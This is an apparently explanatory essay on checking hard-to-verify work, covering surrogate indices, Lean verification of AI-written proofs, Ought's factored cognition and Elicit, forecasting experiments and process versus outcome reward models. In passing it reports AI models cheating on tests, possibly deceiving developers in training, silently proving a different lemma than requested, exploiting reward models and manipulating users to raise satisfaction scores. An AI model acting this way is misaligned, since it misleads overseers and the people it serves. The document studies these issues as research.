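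Researchers can test the index by waiting for the actual outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with estimates from revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. The paper also compared targeting by the index with targeting by revenue from the first one to six months. Targeting by early revenue did no detectably better than existing practice. These results are good evidence that the method can work over 18 months in a business with plenty of past data. They are much weaker evidence about effects over 30 years, which would take 30 years to test in the same way.

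### Policies that these methods can't reach

Trials, natural experiments and surrogate indices all require many comparable cases, and a surrogate index also requires older cases whose long-term outcomes are known. Some of the most important decisions have neither. A country adopts a constitution or joins a currency union once, under circumstances that won't recur.

Decisions about how to govern AI have a severe form of the same problem. Nobody has thirty years of records on countries that regulated advanced AI, so there is no data for estimating μ. Countries are also poor comparisons for one another, because the same few companies operate in many of them and may change their products everywhere in response to one country's law. A treaty signed by many governments may also affect countries that didn't sign it.

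Officials could measure something early, such as the number of accidents AI companies report. But a rise might mean that systems had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest, and without past cases nobody can estimate which is more likely. Officials can also test parts of a policy, for instance by planting faults in AI systems to see whether inspectors find them. This would measure how good the inspectors are, but it couldn't show whether having them leads to better outcomes over the next thirty years.

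### Sorting theoretical work by the available check

Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written, but other theoretical research has no comparable check, now or later.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they mainly check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they run experiments, test predictions or check mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it. His examples come from AI alignment. The table follows his division but separates proofs from experiments, since a machine can check a proof.

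| Kind of work | Available check | Example from alignment research | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a measurement | Measure again | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests | Whether the measurement captures what matters |
| Formal proof | Verify every step | A theorem about agents that fit a given definition | Whether the definition fits real systems |
| Experiment | Repeat it or test a new prediction | Training a model on insecure code and seeing whether it misbehaves elsewhere | How to interpret the result |
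| Definition, conceptual argument or choice of direction | Think and argue | Defining agency, or arguing that a safety plan would work | Almost everything |

Carlsmith classifies work by how people can evaluate it, regardless of how much conceptual thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Economics is harder to evaluate than physics because economists often can't run controlled experiments.

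A claim's category also depends on when it is judged. A claim about the world in 2060 has a true answer, but it is conceptual for anyone judging it today. Some claims in alignment research have become testable. For example, people argued for years about whether AI systems might deceive their developers during training, and researchers can now run experiments on some versions of that question.

### Where the checking of a proof stops

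On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing, far less time than a human referee would need to check a long proof.

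OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

The rest depended on human readers, who soon found mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. This is consistent with Lean catching errors that people miss, but one day of corrections to one release can't show how many errors remain in the manuscripts with or without Lean proofs.

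A Lean proof can also be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked for a Lean version of that proof, but ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the original proof.

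They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof is different.

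Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but Lean hasn't verified the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. No program can do that in every case. But their result is about all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one paper with its Lean version line by line.

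This gap also affects training. If a developer rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, the label is reliable for the formal proof, provided someone has checked that the formal theorem is the intended one. But training on that label can't teach the model to write a correct or readable paper.

Lean can't show whether a result is new or important either. Scientific American reported that mathematicians found an earlier result from Astra less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Someone had to know those papers to notice the overlap.

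Sometimes outsiders can't check a claimed result because the work hasn't been released. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of modern physics. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

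### Work that no proof or experiment can settle

A definition of agency can be precise enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it and still be a bad definition, because it includes thermostats or leaves out companies. People can look for such cases, but they then have to judge whether each one counts against the definition. The choice of a research direction is even harder to check. If a direction fails, its supporters can say it needed more time, and the counterfactual is again missing, because nobody sees what the same researchers would have found in a different direction.

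Carlsmith thinks people have evaluated normal science fairly well and conceptual research much less well, because disagreements in conceptual research are common and last a long time. He still finds expert opinion somewhat informative. Philosophers, for instance, agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true. But alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work is good, so a developer who wants to train a model to match top experts has to decide whose opinion to use.

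He is still cautiously optimistic. He expects developers to automate experimental alignment research first, because they can check it, and then use a great deal of that research to improve how they evaluate the rest. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. He also points out that conceptual research might be easier to automate in one respect, since it doesn't need to wait for experiments.

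Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), doubt that this kind of plan is safe. They argue that alignment research contains many tasks that are hard to supervise, and that AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without trying to sabotage anything. Developers might then release a dangerous system by accident.

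The dispute is partly about how much conceptual work the early stages involve. Carlsmith thinks developers may not need major conceptual advances to build an AI that does alignment research as well as top experts. But he accepts that someone must combine the experimental results into an overall judgment of risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. I think this step is the weakest point in the plan. The argument connecting the experiments in a safety assessment could be wrong even if every experiment is sound, and unlike the experiments, it has no independent check.

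A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that alignment research may be harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable, however much effort people put in. Capabilities research is eventually tested by measures such as revenue, and people can recover from a failure and try again. The commenter argues that alignment research has only fallible human judgment as its final test.

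### Peer review and citations as labels

Where no direct check exists, a developer could rely on other researchers' opinions instead, training a model to write papers that reviewers accept or that other papers cite. Acceptance decisions and citations are plentiful, but they arrive late and measure quality poorly.

Experts usually take months or years to review major mathematical results, according to the International Business Times article *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Citations take longer, since other people have to read a paper, use it and publish their own work. By then, a developer may have replaced the model that wrote the original paper.

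First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, shows how uncertain expert review can be even in mathematics. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The organisers found that publicly available AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried the problems with an internal model and consulted experts on the results. It said in one statement that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct, and in another that at least six did. Mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether solutions to such problems are correct without expert review. Conceptual arguments are harder to review, because reviewers can't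 point to a line that fails to follow.

A developer could reduce the noise by asking more reviewers. Suppose the scores that any two reviewers give the same paper have a correlation of r. If k reviewers score each paper, the share of the variation in their average score that reflects a view reviewers have in common is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between reviewers' scores is 0.3, for example, this share is 30% for one reviewer and 56% for three. Reaching 90% would take 21 reviewers per paper. Even then, the average would measure only what reviewers agree on. If they all prefer a fashionable approach or overlook the same mistake, adding reviewers makes the label more consistent but not more accurate.

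A paper may collect many citations because it is useful, but also because its field is large or because many people want to refute it. A model trained to earn citations could learn to pick crowded topics and write attractive introductions.

Peer review also depends on customs that AI-written work may not follow. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which advised OpenAI on its October release, describes these customs. Mathematicians expect authors to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians who write important papers also give talks and answer colleagues' questions. A reviewer can therefore assume that at least one competent person has checked the proof and will be embarrassed if it fails. People can now publish a model's proof without being able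 to understand or verify it, so the reviewer may be the first person to check it.

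## Dividing a question into steps that people can check

Although nobody can score a forecast for the 2050s today, a person can quickly check whether a study the forecaster relied on used a placebo. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking long tasks into short ones like this.

People can demonstrate a short task or rate a model's attempts at it. They can also fix a step that keeps failing without changing the others.

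Either a developer or the system itself can divide the question. In one of Ought's examples, the developer of a search engine divides the question of whether a result is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and trains a separate network to answer each. Ought thought it would scale better to have the system divide the question, and pointed out that dividing a task is itself a task, which people can demonstrate and rate like any other.

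### A vaccine over thirty years

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many deaths a new childhood vaccine would prevent over 30 years. The question divides into the deaths that the vaccine prevents and any that it causes. For each year t,

deaths prevented = children vaccinated × yearly risk of death without the vaccine × protection in year t.

Each term leads to further questions, and people can check some of them much better than others.

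| Subquestion | What someone can check today | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the vaccine protect in its first years? | The trial results, and whether the trial was sound | Little |
| What harm does it do within months? | Trial and safety-monitoring records | Harms too rare to appear in a trial |
| How fast does protection fade? | The years the trial covers, and records of similar older vaccines | The remaining decades |
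| How many children would die without it? | Past death rates | Future rates, which become a counterfactual once the ministry starts vaccinating |
| Will the germ evolve to escape it? | How fast the germ has changed so far | Whether it will escape |
| Will parents keep accepting it? | Current uptake | Uptake in 2050 |
| Do these questions cover everything important? | Whether reviewers can name a missing one | Whether there is one that nobody has thought of |

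Much can depend on the open parts, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ministry vaccinates a million children, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of dying from the disease, and protection starts at 90%. The vaccine prevents 90 deaths in the first year. If protection then falls by 3% a year, the vaccine prevents about 1,800 deaths over 30 years. If it falls by 3% a year up to the fourth year and by 10% a year afterwards, the total is about 1,040. A four-year trial would give the same results in both cases.

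A reviewer could therefore approve every step that uses the trial and still not know which total is right. But the reviewer could check the arithmetic and ask whether the forecaster had looked at how protection from older vaccines faded. The ministry would learn that its answer depends heavily on how protection fades, so it should keep measuring protection after the trial ends.

### Ought's method for improving a decomposition

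After finishing a series of experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, Ought built Elicit, at first to automate parts of judgmental forecasting. Forecasters used it to build probability distributions and track their beliefs over time. By April 2022, Ought had turned Elicit towards reviews of empirical literature, using programs that combine many calls to a language model. The tests that Reppert and colleagues published in January 2023 come from this later work, so they concern scientific papers rather than forecasts.

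Reppert and colleagues called their method iterated decomposition. The developer

1. writes the simplest program that divides the task at all, for example one that finds the most relevant section of a paper and then answers from that section;
2. runs the program on many cases with known answers;
3. scores the results;
4. opens the record of each failed case and finds the step that went wrong;
5. repairs that step, by dividing it further, giving it more context, asking the model to reason before it answers, or rewording the instructions.

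The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the program works well or the time or money runs out.

A program like this may call a language model thousands of times, which makes step 4 laborious. Ought therefore built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free tool that records each function's inputs and outputs and displays the calls as a tree. A developer can open any branch to read the exact prompt and reply, or compare all the calls to one function in a table.

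### Three tests on scientific papers

Reppert and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, starting each time from the version of Elicit already in use. That version ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave only the top one to a language model, which wrote the answer. The researchers measured accuracy on papers they had set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers tested | Starting version | Final version |
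|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: did the trial use one? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Placebo: what was it? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Participant flow: list the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Participant flow: list the groups in each | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Participant flow: describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER: questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the placebo and participant-flow tasks, two paid workers separately wrote an answer for each case, and a trusted Ought worker then decided the final answer, often making substantial changes. The researchers also corrected mistakes in this answer key when they noticed them during testing. People tend to check a key most closely when a program disagrees with it, so these corrections may have slightly favoured the programs.

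**Placebos.** Ought chose this task partly because it was easy and likely to succeed. The starting version of the program misjudged 14 trials. All 14 used a placebo, and each time the program failed to pick the paragraph that showed this most clearly. The researchers then wrote a decomposition modelled on how they read such papers themselves. One branch listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. Another ran the same check on every paragraph and combined the results.

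Almost all the improvement came from the paragraph branch. The branch about groups kept answering "unclear" because it concluded that participants might know which treatment they were getting. In one published example, the paper described a placebo in a bottle identical to the antibiotic's, but the model still answered that participants could tell which one they were getting. ICE made this mistake easy to see.

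The researchers also wrote a rule that only searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It was 94% accurate on whether there was a placebo, getting only two fewer trials right than the full decomposition. It was only 10% accurate on describing the placebo, where the information was often scattered through the paper. The decomposition did much better there, but there were only 20 cases, so its gain from 25% to 65% meant 13 right answers instead of 5.

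**Participant flow.** The program had to list the experiments in a paper and the groups in each, then describe how well each group followed its treatment. The starting version again failed mostly because it chose the wrong paragraph. When the researchers gave it the right passages, its accuracy on adherence rose from 53% to 77%.

They fixed the selection step by showing the model each paragraph, calculating how likely it was to reply that the answer wasn't there, and keeping the paragraphs for which that reply was unlikely. The share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61%. Including examples of experts' answers in the prompt, to show the model how much detail to give, raised accuracy to 70%.

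The starting version is a weak baseline for the adherence score, because it did worse than a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have. Only 56 of the 135 groups had any information about adherence in the paper, so such a program would have been right about 59% of the time. The final version beat that rate by about 12 percentage points.

Adding steps didn't always help. The researchers tried a step that reread the selected paragraphs together and dropped the unnecessary ones. When they added it to the improved selection step, accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54%.

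**QASPER** is a public collection of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing, with answers by experts. The researchers sampled 100 questions, leaving out those that needed tables or figures, and counted an answer as correct if it meant the same as the expert's. The best program from the participant-flow task, with QASPER examples in its prompt, got 69% correct, compared with 38% for the starting version. This suggests that a decomposition developed on medical trials can work on a different kind of paper.

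These results are good evidence that developers could find and repair weak steps in 2022. Most of the gains came from helping a model use a paper longer than the about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) it could take in at once. Current models can take in a whole paper, so the same repairs would probably help less now.

### Without an answer key

Reppert and colleagues write that they "always have access to the correct answer". Their method uses the correct answer in steps 2 to 4, to choose the test cases, score the program and find the records worth opening. The developer also uses it on the next round to check whether a repair worked.

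Without an answer key, a developer can still run the program but has to find its failures by reading the records. This is hard in the placebo task, because a model that answers "no placebo" after reading one paragraph that doesn't mention a placebo has reasoned sensibly from that paragraph. The mistake was in choosing that paragraph, and a supervisor would have to search the rest of the paper to notice it. The answer key identified all 14 such cases at once.

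The developer also couldn't measure which steps were useful. The branch about trial groups followed sensible reasoning but contributed almost nothing. Someone judging the program by its logic alone might well have kept that branch and dropped the slower search through every paragraph.

Developers can get around this by developing the program on similar questions with known answers, then using it where the answers are missing. The QASPER result supports this across subjects, but both tasks involve finding something already written in a paper. A forecast for 2056 also requires judging how far the past is a guide, and nobody has known answers for checking such judgments over 30 years. In the vaccine example, developers could test the retrieval and arithmetic this way, but not the guess about fading.

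Supervisors may also learn something by asking a model further questions. Reppert and colleagues cite experiments by Xie and coworkers in which people who could ask a language model subquestions became better at judging when it was correct. Those experiments, too, used questions with known answers, so they don't show that the technique works on questions about the distant future.

### How errors compound

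Suppose a task needs ten steps, each of which is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If one wrong step is enough to spoil the answer, the chance of a right answer is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

For a 10-step task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time. At that accuracy, a 100-step task would succeed only 37% of the time.

A developer can reduce these errors with redundancy. If three models do each step and the majority decides, a step is right with probability

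0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993,

and all ten steps are right 93% of the time. This assumes that the three models make mistakes independently. If half of each model's errors come from a misunderstanding that all three have in common, the figure falls to about 76%. Three copies of the same model are likely to have many misunderstandings in common, so different methods or different sources should help more than repetition. Ought tried to get this benefit by combining the two branches in the placebo program, although one of them turned out to contribute little.

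Another remedy is to have a reviewer check each step. If the reviewer catches four out of five wrong steps and someone then corrects them, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole task 90%. But the reviewer has to be able to recognise a wrong step, which is realistic for a misread trial report and much less so for an estimate of how a virus will evolve.

A numerical estimate can survive many small errors, unlike a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins everything. If the vaccine estimate multiplies five numbers, and each is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If all five are too high by that factor, the result is off by a factor of 7.6. A forecaster who is optimistic about vaccines in general could easily make all five errors in the same direction.

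### Right answers to the parts, wrong answer to the whole

A model can also answer every subquestion correctly and still get the full question wrong. For instance, it might know who wrote a certain book and where that person was born, but give the wrong answer when asked where the book's author was born. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Press and coworkers that measured how often this happens. When a model could answer every subquestion, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time, a share they called the compositionality gap.

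The gap narrowed when the model wrote out its reasoning, and narrowed further when it generated and answered follow-up questions, which gives some support to decomposition. Reppert and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Wies and coworkers that some combined problems a model can't learn from final answers alone become learnable when it also trains on the intermediate answers.

A question missing from the tree is harder to deal with. Suppose the vaccine suppresses one strain of a disease and a more dangerous strain takes its place. If the ministry's tree has no branch about other strains, every leaf could be correct and the forecast could still be badly wrong. Checking the leaves more carefully wouldn't reveal this. Someone has to check how the question was divided, and no test shows that a list of considerations is complete.

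Some tasks are also hard to divide because the parts don't make sense alone. For example, a paragraph may mention "the second group", which the paper described three pages earlier. Reppert and colleagues tried a step that added the missing context to each paragraph in square brackets. Compared with improved selection alone, this step raised the program's accuracy from 55% to 65% on listing experiments, but lowered it from 78% to 75% on groups and from 61% to 54% on adherence. Most of the adherence passages were already clear, and the extra text led the model to make mistakes.

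Checklists may be of limited use for judging the quality of a study. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online summary of research on AI search tools, concludes that combining human and model judgments may improve simple checklist appraisals, but that the benefit falls sharply when the appraisal needs complex judgments about context. Long-range policy questions require many such judgments. Someone may still find better ways to divide these questions into steps, since people have put far less effort into this than into training models end to end.

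### Forecasters accountable for process or outcome

A randomised experiment with people gives some evidence about rewarding good reasoning in forecasting. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. The 1,850 participants could make forecasts on up to 137 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

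Everyone in the main experiment had the same 90 minutes of training, which covered habits such as looking for base rates and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups and judged one on accuracy, one on the quality of its process, and one on both, weighted equally.

Half of the process score measured behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they gave. For the rest, about 11 other trained forecasters read each written justification, with the probability removed, and rated how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

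The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group was larger on later questions. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and the mixed group did about as well as the outcome group.

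People who reported using the recommended habits were more accurate in all three conditions, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. A habit associated with good forecasting may stop indicating accuracy once people earn points for it, perhaps because they add links and comments that don't change their forecasts. The same could happen with a model rewarded for steps that look careful.

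The process group was better at convincing others. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one of its justifications, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes made the forecasts more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' justifications.

This experiment is evidence against process supervision when outcomes arrive within months. It is weaker evidence about thirty-year questions, where nobody can offer outcome scores and people must judge a forecast by its process or not judge it at all. The tournament did include a group with no accountability, which scored 0.41, but the researchers recruited its members separately and didn't consider them well matched with the others.

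The process group also had help that long-range forecasters wouldn't have. Its members learned how their questions turned out, and the researchers had used three years of scored forecasts to decide what counted as good process. But the researchers tested only one design, in which raters judged each justification as a whole rather than step by step. Clearer feedback on particular mistakes might have worked better.

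### Ought and Elicit since 2022

In the summer of 2022, Ought had ten staff and was still pursuing the aims it had set out that April. Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was then ahead of outcome-based training, because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to overtake it unless developers had much better tools, and they hoped models would eventually design, check and repair decompositions themselves.

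Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate public benefit corporation, and that most of its staff had moved there. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month. In October, Elicit still named process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety.

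The product has since moved away from a fixed sequence of steps. In December 2025 Elicit began testing agents, which choose many of their own steps, because its customers needed more than systematic reviews of academic papers. They also wanted to compare regulatory filings or analyse company announcements. In August 2026 Elicit launched a research agent for "high-stakes decisions" in science. Elicit says the software that directs the agent is "trained to avoid reasoning mistakes".

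Some user features keep part of the original idea. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, describe how researchers can write down a procedure, including which sources to check and what evidence to prioritise, and share it with colleagues. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* advertises citations for individual sentences, which let a reader check a claim against its source. These features make checking easier, but neither source shows how often users do it.

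Elicit still relies on answer keys to measure progress. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which experts have listed the relevant papers. By the company's own figures, Elicit found 60.3% of those papers in its first 50 results, compared with 40.3% for the next-best system. The studies in the AI Search Evidence Wiki are more mixed. More of the papers Elicit returned were relevant than in the searches behind published reviews, but it missed more of the relevant papers, and its results varied when people repeated a search. Its accuracy at extracting data from papers also varied by field, so people still need to check what it extracts.

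## Training a model on judgments of its reasoning steps

Ought's developers improved their programs by fixing individual steps, without changing the language models' weights. Developers can also use judgments of steps to train a model. Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers usually collect a limited number and train a second model, called a process reward model, to imitate them. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right.

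### How a process reward model works

Suppose a model has to work out how many pens a teacher has left after buying 3 boxes of 12 and giving away 6 pens. The answer is 30.

The developer first has the model write many solutions with one step per line, so that a program can split them. Someone then labels each step 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finally, the developer trains a language model to read the problem and the solution up to step i, and to output rᵢ, the probability that step i is right. If the labels are yᵢ and the solution has K steps, the loss is

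step loss = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to K.

An outcome reward model needs only one label y for each solution, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one, and it makes one prediction r:

outcome loss = −[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)].

Both are logarithmic scores, like the one for forecasts of rare events, so they penalize confident mistakes heavily. Giving a wrong step a 0.9 probability of being correct adds 2.3 to the loss, while giving it 0.2 adds 0.22.

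Developers can use the trained scorer to choose among answers. The model writes N solutions, and the one the scorer ranks highest becomes the answer. A solution's score can be the product of its step scores or the lowest of them. Steps that score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 have a product of 0.26 and a minimum of 0.3. The product penalizes length, so twenty steps that all score 0.95 have a product of only 0.36, although their minimum is 0.95.

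The other use is as a reward in reinforcement learning:

outcome reward = 1 after the last step if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise

step reward = rᵢ after each step i.

Developers without a known answer can use an outcome reward model's score in place of the 1 or 0.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared these methods on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They trained their process reward model on 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. They then counted the solutions with wrong final answers and, among those with right answers, the ones with at least one wrong step. For the second count, human raters read solutions to 200 problems for each system.

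| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
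| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers alone got almost as many answers right as models trained to imitate full solutions, and their training required one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But nearly a fifth of their right answers came from reasoning that contained a wrong step. For example, one problem asked how many face masks someone uses in two days. A model correctly calculated six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got the right answer.

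The raters often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% if one objection were enough. The small differences at the bottom of the table therefore mean little, and the experiment gives no clear evidence that human step labels train a better scorer than final answers do.

One reason is that the outcome reward model had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, manipulating users can make them report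 more satisfaction.

A correct forecast is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a correct answer in arithmetic. A forecaster who says there will be no war next year is usually right, even if the reasoning is poor. An outcome reward model trained on such forecasts could learn to give high scores to confident predictions of no change without learning to recognise a good argument.

### More labels on harder problems

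OpenAI ran a larger comparison the next year in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), using a collection of competition problems called MATH and a version of GPT-4 from before its reinforcement learning stage. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as one that was technically valid but a poor idea. The final training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

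The researchers tested the scorers by having each choose from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model chose a right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Four methods of turning step scores into a solution score gave similar results, between 77.4% and 78.2%.

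This wasn't a clean comparison, because the two scorers had trained on different solutions. The outcome model had over ten times as many, but people had labelled mostly wrong solutions that had fooled an earlier process model, which taught the new one more per label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models. The large process model stood in for the human labellers, so they could give identical solutions different kinds of labels:

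- whether each step was right, up to the first mistake;
- whether every step was right, as a single label;
- whether the final answer was right.

Step labels produced the best scorer at every size of training set. A single label for whether every step was right produced a better scorer than checking the final answer, because it didn't reward solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. Step labels did better still because they also show where the mistake is. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so a model learns little from being told only that an attempt failed.

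Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains why the DeepMind study found less benefit. In their own data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in that DeepMind used its scorers as rewards, while OpenAI used them only to choose among finished solutions. The OpenAI results therefore don't show what happens when a model trains against a process reward model and can learn to exploit its mistakes.

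The process reward model did make mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags, each with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The model accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour that Alice moved and can return either.

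### Whether people can label steps without the answer

In principle, people can label reasoning steps without knowing the final answer. A reader can see that 36 − 6 isn't 42 without knowing what the problem was asking. Lightman and colleagues point out that when the answer is hard to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Labeling steps would then take people no more work than labeling outcomes.

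But neither experiment tested how well people judge steps without knowing the answer. DeepMind's annotators saw a reference solution, and OpenAI gave its labellers the final answer because it sometimes helped people notice their own misunderstandings. OpenAI also used final answers to find convincing wrong solutions for people to label, and to measure how well each scorer worked.

Developers could test how much knowing the answer helps labellers judge reasoning steps by giving the answers to some mathematics problems to one group of labellers and hiding them from another. If the labels were much less accurate without the answers, that would be a bad sign for thirty-year forecasts, where the steps are harder to judge and nobody has the answer.

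Quality control would be harder too. OpenAI accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. For a step such as "protection from this vaccine will keep fading at the same rate", a developer could check whether labellers agree with an expert, but not whether the expert is right.

### Automatic labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can reach the right answer. To label a step, a program keeps the solution up to that point and has a model finish it N times. If a* is the known answer, the two possible labels are

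soft label = (number of continuations that end in a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation ends in a*, and 0 if none does.

In the pens example with N = 8, the first step is "3 × 12 = 36". If seven of the eight continuations reach 30, the soft label is 7/8, or 0.875, and the hard label is 1. The second step, "36 + 6 = 42", is wrong because it adds 6 instead of subtracting it. If seven continuations repeat the mistake and one corrects it and reaches 30, the soft label falls to 0.125. The hard label is still 1, so the wrong step is labeled good.

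The opposite error, labeling a correct step as wrong, is common on difficult problems. If a step is right but the model solves the problem from there only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight continuations fail, in which case both labels are 0.

Shao and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their scorer on the hard labels, which fitted more easily into ordinary language-model training. The labels were still good enough to help. When the scorer chose among 256 solutions from LLaMA2-70B, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% when an outcome reward model chose. When the scorer provided the reward for training a smaller model, Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model.

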